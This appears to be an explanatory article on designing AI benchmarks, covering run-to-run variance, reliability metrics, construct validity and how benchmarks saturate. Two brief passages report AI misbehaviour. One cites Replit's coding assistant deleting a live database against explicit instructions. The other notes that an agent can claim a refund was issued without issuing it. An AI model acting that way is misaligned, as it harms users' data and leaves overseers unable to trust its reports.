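# Designing AI benchmarks that reward reliability and resist saturation

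## What a benchmark measures, and the choice between best and dependable performance

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks, a way of running AI systems on them and a scoring rule. People use benchmarks to compare systems. Developers, meaning organisations that train AI models or sell systems built on them, publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers read the scores when they choose a product. Governments also rely on benchmarks. The EU AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks", as the Oxford Internet Institute noted in *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025).

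Most benchmarks report an average, the share of tasks that a system completes. The leading systems often reach the top of the scale within a year or two, which researchers call saturation, and the average then no longer distinguishes them. Even before saturation, an average does not show whether a system that completed a task once will complete it again. Anyone building or judging a benchmark needs to decide early what its score should mean.

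### The parts of a benchmark

Suppose an online shop wants to know whether an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools as well as writing text, can handle its refund requests. The shop draws 100 requests from last year's mail and removes the names. Each request becomes a task with a customer's message, an order record, the shop's refund policy and a correct result, which may be a refund of a certain amount, a refusal, or a handover to a member of staff. One customer wants her money back for a kettle that arrived cracked. Another wants a refund on shoes he bought 14 months ago, although the policy allows only 30 days.

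The harness is the software that presents the tasks, runs the system and collects its score. For each refund request it loads a fresh copy of the order database and delivers the customer's message. It may also run a second language model that plays the customer and answers the agent's questions. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes this arrangement as common.

A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop in which to act: when the model writes a command to look up an order, the scaffold runs the query and passes back the result. A score therefore belongs to a model and a scaffold together, and the scaffold can matter a great deal. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the coding model Devstral-2 on the same 500 tasks in two scaffolds; it solved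 63.5% of them in one and 34.9% in the other. (Anthropic's guide uses "agent harness" for the scaffold, so "harness" in a published result can mean either piece of software.)

The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For refunds, a short program can compare the order database at the end of the attempt with the correct result. It should check the database rather than the agent's closing message, because an agent can write that the refund is on its way without having issued one. The metric turns the 100 verdicts into a number, most simply the percentage of successes, and a leaderboard ranks systems by that number.

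### Why the same agent scores differently on repeated runs

Suppose the shop's agent completes 81 requests on Monday and 77 on Tuesday, although nobody changed anything in between. Part of the explanation is deliberate randomness. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running it usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks something other than the most probable token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so the output should repeat exactly.

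Even at temperature 0, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that one model gave 80 different answers when it received the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

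The cause is rounding. Computers keep only so many digits, so the order in which they add numbers slightly changes the total. A server that processes many users' requests together adds in a different order depending on how busy it is, and when two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one scores higher. When the engineers installed software that keeps the order the same regardless of load, all 1,000 answers were identical. But the software was slower. In a separate test, their best version took 42 seconds to do work that the standard software finished in 26.

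Agents have further sources of variation. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts them by layer, using a refund dispute as its running example. Given the same message, the agent might ask the customer a question in one run, check the account first in another, and recommend passing the case to staff in a third. Each step builds on the earlier ones, so a difference of a few words can lead to a different decision. Outside the model, database rows change, connections time out, and the scaffold may retrieve a different passage of the policy. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random draw, doesn't prevent any of this.

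Bjarnason and colleagues measured the combined effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from public code projects. They ran three models ten times in every combination of two scaffolds and two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 attempts. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature 0 did not narrow the spread, and in one scaffold it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Many papers claim an improvement of two or three points based on a single run, and a gap that small may be luck.

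Scores vary far more between runs on a single task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in commercial software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in its first run and 0.10 in its third. A Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs.

### Two agents that both score 80%

Two hypothetical agents at the shop both average 80 out of 100. Agent A succeeds on 80% of its attempts at every request. Agent B always completes the same 80 requests and always fails the other 20. Distinguishing them takes a second run, in which Agent B would fail the same 20 requests again and Agent A would fail mostly different ones.

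| Two runs of the 100 requests (invented) | Agent A, on average | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score in each run | 80 | 80 |
| Requests completed both times | 64 | 80 |
| Requests completed once and failed once | 32 | 0 |
| Requests failed both times | 4 | 20 |

The shop can use agent B if staff can recognise the 20 hard requests before the agent handles them. For example, if all 20 involve orders that customers paid for partly with a gift card, the shop can send gift-card orders to a person and leave the rest to B. Agent A could fail on any request, so staff would have to check all 100 to catch about 20 failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy cannot distinguish predictable failure on particular tasks from random failure at the same rate. Drawing on practice in aviation and nuclear power, they prefer a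 system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably.

B is much less appealing if the 20 requests it always gets wrong have nothing visible in common. A customer who wrote in again would get the same wrong answer. A does well where somebody can easily check whether an attempt worked. A programmer with good automatic tests can let A try until the tests pass, and A will complete nearly every task. This doesn't work for refunds, because the money is gone by the time anyone notices the mistake.

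Real agents fall between A and B. In one configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues ran, DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% on average. With five attempts per task, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once (pass@5) but only 15.5% on all five attempts (pass^5).

### Deciding what the score should be evidence for

All three of those percentages correctly describe DeepSWE-preview. Which one a benchmark should report depends on the claim the score is meant to support, so designers should settle that claim first.

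Some claims are about what a system could do, such as whether a model can break into a protected server. If the model succeeds once in 50 attempts, its 2% average makes it look incapable. But an attacker can make 50 attempts and use the one that worked, so for this kind of dangerous capability the best attempt matters, and an average hides it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which Phuong and colleagues repeated their trials and found that the highest scores came from outputs the models rarely produced. The models could do the tasks but were unlikely to succeed on any one try. The argument is weaker where an attacker gets only one try or cannot tell a success from a failure, because the danger then also depends on how reliably the model succeeds.

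Claims about deployment need a different score, because a customer sends one request and gets one answer. It doesn't help her that the agent would have got it right on the third try. Anthropic's guide likewise recommends counting any success where one is enough, and requiring consistency from agents that face customers. The same tasks can measure capability first and reliability later. Once an agent passes most of them, Anthropic keeps them to check that it can still do them reliably.

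How reliable an agent has to be depends largely on whether anyone checks its work. Say the shop receives 1,000 requests a day (the figures are again invented) and the agent gets 80% of them right, making 200 errors. If a member of staff reviews every decision and catches 95% of the errors, 10 reach customers. Without the reviewer, the agent would have to be right 99% of the time to let only 10 through. A benchmark of 100 requests, each attempted once, may show that an agent is fit for the first arrangement but be useless for judging the second, because it can hardly distinguish 97% accuracy from 99%.

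Some errors also do more harm than others. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database against explicit instructions. They count the severity of failures as part of reliability, along with consistency, robustness and predictability.

### Construct validity

A score can fail to support a claim even when the claim is clear. If the refund grader also requires a final summary in a rigid format and fails any attempt with a missing field, an agent that pays the right customer the right amount may score zero. The benchmark then partly tests whether agents can fill in a form. Whether a test measures what it is meant to measure is a question of construct validity, an idea psychologists developed for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Bean and colleagues define it for benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for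 claims about the phenomenon of interest.

Their paper is the largest survey of how benchmark builders deal with the problem. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, three on machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three on language processing (2020 to 2024), and a keyword search left 2,189. A language model narrowed those to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

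The reviewers found definitions in 78.2% of the papers, but 47.8% of those definitions covered ideas that people define differently, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Builders relied entirely on readily available data for 12.3% of the benchmarks and partly for another 27.0%. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

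These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read the same paper in 46 cases, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The survey also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which are influential. Still, a figure as low as 16.0% would remain low even if reviewers disagreed fairly often.

Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations, each with a checklist:

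1. Define the phenomenon, including what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure that phenomenon and nothing else.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range of cases.
4. State the limits of any data taken from older benchmarks.
5. Prepare for contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data.
6. Use statistics when comparing models.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the benchmark as a measure of the thing in question.

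They apply the list to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid for measuring school mathematics. They are more doubtful about treating its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. The Oxford Internet Institute gives a similar example, in which people claim that a model has doctor-level expertise because it scored well on a multiple-choice medical exam.

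A checklist relies on what builders write about their own work. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, instead ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks with the same stated subject rank models alike. Safety benchmarks on the same subject often agreed only weakly, while benchmarks of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as benchmarks of the same capability. BBQ-accuracy, often the only bias benchmark that companies report with a new model, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. Weak agreement doesn't show that either benchmark is flawed, because two sound benchmarks can define a word like "reasoning" differently. The BBQ result is harder to explain this way, and a builder who can run a few dozen models on a new benchmark and related ones could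 check for the same pattern before release.

A benchmark can be well engineered and still measure the wrong thing. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) scored 24 benchmarks from 0 to 15 against 46 criteria for design, implementation, documentation and maintenance, but left construct validity to specialists in each field. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that developers long quoted in their announcements, came last with 5.5. The builders of 14 benchmarks had neither run a model more than once nor reported any uncertainty, and the builders of 17 supplied no easy way to reproduce the published results.

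For the refund benchmark, the checklist from Bean and colleagues leads to a claim like this one (invented):

> The score estimates how dependably an agent (a named model in a named scaffold) settles written refund requests to one online shop without staff checking the result. An agent settles a request if it leaves the order database in the state that the shop's policy requires; the tone, speed and format of its messages do not count. The 100 requests are a random sample of last year's mail, with fixed shares of refunds, refusals and handovers, and two staff members agreed on the correct result for each. Every agent attempts each request several times and earns credit for it only if all attempts succeed. The shop reports results separately for each type of request, with their uncertainty, and publishes an analysis of the failures. The score cannot be used to draw conclusions about telephone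 calls, other shops' policies or customer service in general.

The paragraph commits the builder to getting a second opinion on every correct result and running repeated attempts, among other things. It also makes misuse easier to spot, because a supplier who advertised the score as proof of "customer-service ability" would contradict the paragraph's last sentence. A shop whose staff approve every refund could use the same 100 requests, but the first sentence of its version would have to mention the reviewer, and the average score might reasonably be enough for that shop.

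## What saturation is and what makes it come sooner or later

The four benchmarks below were all meant to contain tasks that the best AI systems could not do. Three launched in 2025 and the fourth in March 2026.

| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Later score | Changes and cautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | about 5%, July 2025 | 98%, September 2026 | Different task set: 50 problems at launch, a corrected 43 later |
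| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract grid puzzles) | under 10%, March 2025 | 84.6%, February 2026 | Stronger models have appeared since |
| ARC-AGI-3 (small games with unexplained rules) | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | Depends on the harness: OpenAI reports 99.9% with another one |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | under 10%, January 2025 | 48.4%, February 2026 | Stronger models have appeared since; some evaluators now use a replacement set |

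QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives the launch score for FrontierMath. OpenAI, the model's developer, reported the 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI series, published the 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Google announced the February figures for its Gemini 3 Deep Think model. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) first posted *Humanity's Last Exam* on 24 January 2025. By late October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis had moved it to the "legacy" evaluations in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its description of its methods, and was using HLE-Diamond instead.

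Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 98% in 14 months, a fairly normal lifespan for a benchmark. The host of a podcast from Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, estimated that most benchmarks last a few months and very good ones a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads the institute's benchmarking team, cited GPQA as a long-lived example. Experts wrote its graduate-level science questions in late 2023 and tested them on specialists in other fields, and in his view models did not saturate it until the winter of 2025.

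Developers often stop quoting a benchmark around this point. None of the four in the table appears among the benchmark graphs that OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 in November 2026, going by the list in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the same happened earlier to MMLU and MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. It also warns that dropping a benchmark doesn't prove saturation, since a developer may do so because the benchmark is expensive to run or because a rival does better on it. The scores are better evidence, but someone has to decide how close together they must be for the benchmark to count as saturated.

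### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and are near the highest level the benchmark allows. If the scores are close together but well below that level, the paper calls it stagnation.

Suppose the five best refund agents all complete 96 or 97 of the shop's 100 requests (all the refund figures here are invented). The benchmark is saturated, and the shop needs harder requests if it still wants to choose between them. Now suppose all five complete about 80 because none of them can handle orders paid for partly with a gift card. The scores are just as close together, but an agent that learned to split a refund between a payment card and a gift card could complete all 100. Replacing the benchmark at that point would discard a useful test.

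The highest valid score may be lower than 100. If the shop recorded the wrong expected result for three requests, a perfect agent scores 97 and has no headroom left. Akhtar and colleagues mention SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found tests that reject working solutions. Some of the plateau there came from the tests rather than the models' limits.

They decided against defining saturation as reaching human level because good human baselines are often missing, and because two models that both beat people may still perform very differently. Their definition also depends on which models are compared. MMLU no longer separates the strongest models, most of which score above 90%, but it can still separate weaker ones. The assessment of Indian models found that they had their best results on older tests of this kind.

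### How the saturation index works

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They generally kept those that were text-only, had a usable leaderboard and appeared in at least five reports, then added others, such as multilingual benchmarks, to fill gaps. Researchers recorded 14 properties of each of the final 60 benchmarks, including age, size and who wrote the tasks.

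The index uses the scores of the best model (s₁) and the fifth-best model (s₅). It compares the gap between them with the standard error of the gap, a measure of how much the gap would typically move by luck if the benchmark had drawn different tasks of the same kind:

standard error = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error

index = exp(−R²)

Here m is the number of tasks the formula counts. When the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.9 or more "very high" saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 "high", 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate", 0.01 to 0.3 "low" and anything smaller "very low".

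One would expect m to be the number of tasks in the benchmark, but they use its square root. Say the shop has expanded its benchmark to 500 requests, and the best agent completes 80% of them and the fifth-best 77%. The choice of m then changes the result completely:

| 500 requests, scores of 80% and 77% (invented) | Square root of the number of tasks | Full number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| m | 22.4 | 500 |
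| Standard error of the gap | 12.3 points | 2.6 points |
| R | 0.24 | 1.16 |
| Index | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Label | very high | low |

The formula uses the square root of the task count because a few of the 60 benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of tasks. With the full count, their standard errors would be so small that almost any gap would look large. But there is no statistical basis for treating 500 tasks as if they carried only as much information as 22. The formula counts the shop's original set of 100 requests as only 10, so if the best agent scored 80%, the fifth-best would have to be about 12 points behind for the benchmark to avoid the label "high".

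Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks keep roughly the same order whichever count the formula uses (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them keep the same label. For example, the five best models on MATH-500 scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92 when the formula uses the square root of 500. Using all 500 problems instead gives about 0.14, or "low" saturation, even though hardly anyone would call the benchmark useful for comparing leading models. The ranking of benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than any estimate of how many are saturated.

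The labels are misleading in the other direction too. At R = 1.5 the index is about 0.11, which counts as low saturation, but a gap of 1.5 standard errors is not significant at the usual 95% level. That level requires a gap of 1.96, which corresponds to an index of 0.02. Humanity's Last Exam falls in this range, with R = 1.23 and an index of 0.22. Akhtar and colleagues say that it separates the top models well, although the first and fifth are statistically indistinguishable by their own criterion. They are probably right, because R would be about 8.7 if the formula used all 2,500 questions.

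Comparing the first model with the fifth has another drawback. Five equally good agents would still get different scores by luck, and the index compares the luckiest with the unluckiest. If their errors were independent, the gap between those two would average about 1.6 standard errors, which corresponds to an index of 0.07. So when the standard error is accurate, a low index doesn't show that a benchmark can distinguish the leading models. The scores and an ordinary margin of error are a better guide for judging a single benchmark.

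The index also leaves out half of the definition, how close the scores are to the benchmark's ceiling. Because nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues use the best model's score instead, and the leading models are by definition near that. So the index measures only how close together the scores are and cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, whose builders regularly replace its questions, gets 0.99, one of the highest values, although its leaders score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this case as stagnation.

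Desai and colleagues tested for saturation differently, by measuring the gap between the best model and the median one. They excluded four benchmarks where this gap was below 0.05 on a normalised scale. This test is much easier to pass, because a benchmark can separate a strong model from a mediocre one long after it has stopped separating the top five. It suited their purpose, which was to compare rankings of models of all strengths.

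*Benchmark^2* (2026) proposes a score for how well a benchmark separates models. It divides the spread of the models' results by their average and multiplies this by the square root of the share of model pairs that differ by more than two points. As a rule of thumb, it takes a score above 0.4 to mean that the benchmark separates models well, and a score below 0.2 to mean that it hardly does. Dividing by the average favours hard benchmarks, since the same five-point spread counts for eight times as much around an average of 10% as around an average of 80%. The two-point threshold is also the same whether the benchmark has 50 tasks or 5,000.

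### Age, size and the safeguards that seemed to make no difference

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high. Given the problems with the labels, this is best taken as a sign that saturation is common. The study's comparisons between kinds of benchmark are more useful to a builder because they might show which choices make a benchmark last.

Age and the number of tasks had the most consistent association with saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That difference is modest and not statistically significant by itself. The association with age is clearer in a regression, a statistical model that estimates the contribution of each property while holding the others fixed. The regression accounts for 88% of the variation in the index, but a good fit is easier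 to achieve with many properties and only 60 benchmarks.

Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but the formula partly guarantees this result because it includes the number of tasks. If the shop had 50,000 requests and the agents still scored 80% and 77%, the index would drop from 0.94 to 0.55 even though the agents hadn't changed. More tasks do make a comparison more precise, but the study can't show that they also keep the scores of leading models from converging.

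Adding tasks helps only if some systems pass them and others fail. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) checked this for a benchmark of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve models answered 143 questions correctly and all twelve got another 5 wrong, so 148 questions, 36.5% of the benchmark, did not separate any two models. A group of 134 questions accounted for 68.9% of the separation between pairs of models. If every agent completes 70 of the shop's 100 requests, only the other 30 can help rank the agents. The shop may still want to keep the 70, because they show that an agent can handle ordinary mail, but writing 70 more like them would not help it choose an agent.

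Several popular safeguards showed no reliable effect. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between:

- private and public test sets (4 and 56 benchmarks);
- open-ended answers and multiple-choice or similar formats (31 and 28);
- tasks built from templates and tasks written freely (14 and 46).

The evidence on answer formats is the best of these, because the two groups are nearly equal in size and similar in age. For templates, 14 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

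Four private benchmarks are too few to support any conclusion. If two of the four were saturated, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 93%. Yet in slides from June 2026, Akhtar and Reuel list private test sets under "myth busting" and say that they have "no protective effect". The paper's more careful advice, not to rely on secrecy alone, is easier to defend. Private test sets are also meant to keep answers out of training data, and a benchmark can do that well and still saturate because models have improved.

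Benchmarks in several languages looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months compared with 49. Frequently cited benchmarks were more saturated. Both associations faded once the researchers took age into account.

### Whether good design can delay saturation

Having experts write the tasks is the only design choice that Akhtar and colleagues credit with some protection against saturation. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age. Those written by crowd workers, who are paid small sums per task over the internet, were more saturated, but they were also older, so the raw difference between the two groups partly reflects age. The protection may also come simply from experts writing harder questions, in which case a builder could get it by making the questions harder in some other way.

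ARC-AGI, which dates from 2019, is their main example of an expert-made benchmark that resists saturation, but the example has not held up well. They list it among benchmarks that "remain unsaturated despite prolonged exposure". By September 2026, OpenAI had reported a score of 98.5% for GPT-6 Astra on the first version, and Google had reported 84.6% on the second version that February. In their June slides, Akhtar and Reuel instead use the first version as an example of a benchmark where scores stagnated until a new kind of model arrived.

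ARC-AGI-1 lasted for years because the models of the time lacked a skill it required, so its long life was not evidence that it would withstand the next generation. Burnham describes two earlier jumps in ability. The first came around GPT-4, when models mastered simple language tasks. The second came with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and these saturated several mathematics benchmarks almost at once. GPQA survived the second jump, though scores rose sharply. A builder can't know in advance whether a new benchmark will survive the next jump.

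ARC-AGI has kept the same name through three versions of its test. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as measuring "passive fluid intelligence", while the third puts agents into interactive environments that they must adapt to. The third version is in effect a new benchmark, so its low scores at launch do not show that the earlier design was durable.

Akhtar and colleagues suspect that age matters because of exposure. Developers tune their models against a familiar test year after year, and the remaining differences shrink even if no answers leak. But models also improved at nearly everything during those years, and people writing benchmarks in 2019 designed them for much weaker systems, so an old benchmark would tend to saturate even if no developer had ever looked at it. The study has only one snapshot of each benchmark, so it cannot separate the two explanations.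 Akhtar and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that they have not identified the cause.

The recent cases suggest that exposure does not have to be long. ARC-AGI-3 went from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months. Some score increases on that benchmark don't come from new models. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that changing the harness alone tripled GPT-5.6's score.

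If the exposure explanation is right, the remedy is to replace tasks regularly, as Akhtar and colleagues recommend. If general progress is the main cause, fresh tasks of the same difficulty will saturate just as quickly, and the builder needs harder ones. The top models on LiveBench ended up with similar scores despite its regular updates, which is weak evidence that replacing tasks is not enough.

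### When saturation is good news

Saturation can mean that systems have learned the task, though people usually describe it as a failure of the benchmark. A shop that builds a refund benchmark, for example, wants its agents to reach the top eventually. Akhtar and colleagues likewise say that if a benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined capability, scores that converge near its ceiling may show real mastery. They consider saturation a problem when scores converge because the benchmark is too small or too shallow to detect the remaining differences.

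A high average is weak evidence of mastery. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, which looks like saturation, but they averaged only 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across a whole family.

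The stricter score also widened the differences between the five models. They scored within about 2 points of each other on single attempts, but ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% on whole families. Part of the wider range is noise, because there are only 136 families. Even so, the researchers found differences between the leading models without writing harder tasks.

For the refund benchmark, the shop could run each of the five leading agents several times and then try them on 100 new requests from this month's mail. If they still complete 97 of 100, and the three failures come from mistakes in the shop's own records, the agents have probably mastered written refund requests of this kind, and the shop can choose one on price or speed. If they drop to 85 on the new requests, they had become good at the old 100 specifically.

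Mastery of a benchmark's tasks may also mean less than its writers expected. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, said on the podcast that if he had known in 2020 that AI would be able to answer questions like GPQA's, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than those that followed when models reached 50%. Burnham was less disappointed. He thinks a model that does well on GPQA can answer self-contained science questions of that difficulty, and that the mistake was to expect the score to predict anything broader.

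He made a similar case for Winograd schemas, short puzzles in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. Machines that solved them did not immediately transform the world, but they could handle ordinary language flexibly, and the lack of that ability had been one of the main obstacles to making AI useful. Adamczewski doubted that the effects would have been large if progress had stopped there. They disagree about what the score predicted, but neither disputes that the models had learned to do the puzzles.

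Burnham argues that even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release has some value, because it replaces a vague impression that they are good at something with a number. That is true if the tasks are sound. Akhtar and Reuel warn regulators that models can also saturate a benchmark with known flaws. Officials may then treat a question about the models' abilities as settled, even though the benchmark could never have measured those abilities properly.

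## Choosing tasks the best systems cannot yet finish

If experts' questions last longer mainly because they are harder, a builder has to decide how hard to make the tasks at the start. One rule of thumb is that the best current system should score between 0.1% and 10%. The extreme version is to make scores at launch as low as possible, an approach that *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, by the blogger shash42, attributes to SWE-bench co-creator Ofir Press. Konwinski (2024) argues in *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests* that a benchmark today's systems fail shows engineers what to work on. He compares it to a unit test, a small automatic check that fails until a programmer has written working code. His example was SWE-bench, where the leading system then scored 12.5% and the next 3.8%.

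A benchmark on which every system scores zero cannot rank the systems or show that next year's are any closer to succeeding. The tasks may be too hard, but the harness may also fail to provide a file that agents need, or the grader may reject correct results. A few successes make such faults less likely. A score of zero is also imprecise, since an agent with a 3% chance of succeeding on each task would still score zero on 100 tasks about one time in 20.

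A pilot shows how hard a planned benchmark is for current systems. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham advised builders to start by manually giving a coding agent one task and seeing how far it gets. They can then release a few tasks from the harder end of the planned range as a "trial balloon". If systems solve those, builders can change the plan before spending months on the full set.

A benchmark's builder can badly misjudge its difficulty, as Tom Adamczewski did with MirrorCode, which Epoch AI built with the research organisation METR. An agent receives the documentation of a command-line program and a copy that it can run but not read, and has to write a new program that behaves identically. Adamczewski expected this to be very hard, but agents had saturated many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. MirrorCode still had headroom because its programs range from trivial utilities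 to some of roughly 100,000 lines, which the agents had not finished. With this range of difficulty, a better agent completes a few more tasks, whereas a single new model can take the score from near zero to near the ceiling if all the tasks are about equally hard.

A wide range of difficulty is inefficient if every model attempts every question, because strong models pass all the easy questions and weak ones fail all the hard ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses the published results of more than a hundred language models to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. The method then gives harder questions to stronger models. Because percentage scores on different questions would not be comparable, it reports an estimate of each model's ability on a common scale.

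The shop can't apply the 10% limit to its refund benchmark because good agents already complete about 80 of its 100 requests, which were drawn at random from last year's mail. Including only the strangest requests would lower the score to 5%, but the score would no longer estimate how well an agent handles the shop's mail. Low launch scores suit benchmarks that track what systems are newly able to do.

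### Epoch AI's four ways to find harder tasks

Benchmark builders are running out of hard tasks of the traditional kind, which Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes as text-only, easy to grade, and doable by human experts in several hours. It calls this approach obsolete and advises builders to give up at least one of its four elements: the text-only format, a short time horizon (the working time a task takes a skilled person), easy grading, and the superiority of human experts.

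Tasks that don't rely on text can take little work to create. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and asked them to name the step in which each part first appears. People can probably do this in well under half an hour.

Giving up easy grading adds much more work. Epoch AI's example is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a more recent case, First Proof, whose contributors supply problems they have solved in their own research but not yet published. Expert referees judge each solution's correctness, novelty and exposition, as they would for a journal submission, and they have to do this again for every new system.

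| Element given up | Example | How it is scored | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Furniture manual | Correct step for each part | About 40% for top models (May 2026) | About a week of one person's time for a test of this kind |
| Short time horizon | MirrorCode | Same behaviour as the original program | Agents rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines but none of about 100,000 (trials before release) | Up to about a billion tokens per run |
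| Easy grading | First Proof, second round | Two or three referees per solution | 7 of 10 problems received at least one passing grade | 30 referees for 39 submissions |
| Expert human superiority | FrontierMath Erdős | A program checks a formal proof | Best model solved 2 of 68 (at launch, September 2026) | Up to $300 per problem |

Epoch AI considers all four directions far from saturated, but giving up one element may not delay saturation for long. Claude Mythos scored 80% on GraphWalks, which tests how well models keep track of long inputs, while earlier models had scored below 40%. ARC-AGI-3, which arguably belongs with the visual tasks, lost most of its headroom in about six months.

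The shop could add customers' photographs of cracked kettles or give the agent a whole day's mail in which two people claim the same parcel. Either change would make the benchmark harder but keep grading easy, because the order database would still have one correct final state.

### Optimisation tasks

A delivery route can be improved until someone finds the shortest one possible, whereas a refund is either correct or incorrect. For large routing problems, nobody knows the shortest possible route. *ALE-Bench* (2025) uses past problems of this kind from the AtCoder Heuristic Contest, a competition in which entrants write programs for tasks such as routing and scheduling. An agent submits a program, sees how well it did and improves it until time runs out. According to Epoch AI's *ALE-Bench*, each of the 40 problems produces a raw score, which the benchmark converts into a performance value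 using a method similar to chess ratings.

The people who entered the contests provide a human comparison. ALE-Agent, a system built for these problems, finished 21st among more than 1,000 people in a live contest, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. AI systems have since passed the winners of at least one contest. Wizwand's *Scheduling on AtCoder Heuristic Contest ahc058 (official leaderboard)* lists these results from January 2026:

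| Entrant | Score |
|---|---|
| TTT-Discover (AI) | 848,414,228 |
| ALE-Agent (AI) | 848,373,282 |
| Best human | 847,674,723 |
| Fifth-best human | 845,324,831 |
| Best of 25,600 attempts by the model gpt-oss-120b | 772,429,752 |

The two AI systems beat the best human by less than 0.1%, and less than 0.4% separates the top seven entrants. An optimisation task's scoring rule sets no maximum score, but scores can still bunch together as they approach the best possible solution. Because the optimum is unknown, we can't tell how much further scores could improve.

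AlgoTune applies the same idea to speed by scoring agents on how much faster they make general-purpose numerical programs. The score can keep rising as long as someone finds a faster method.

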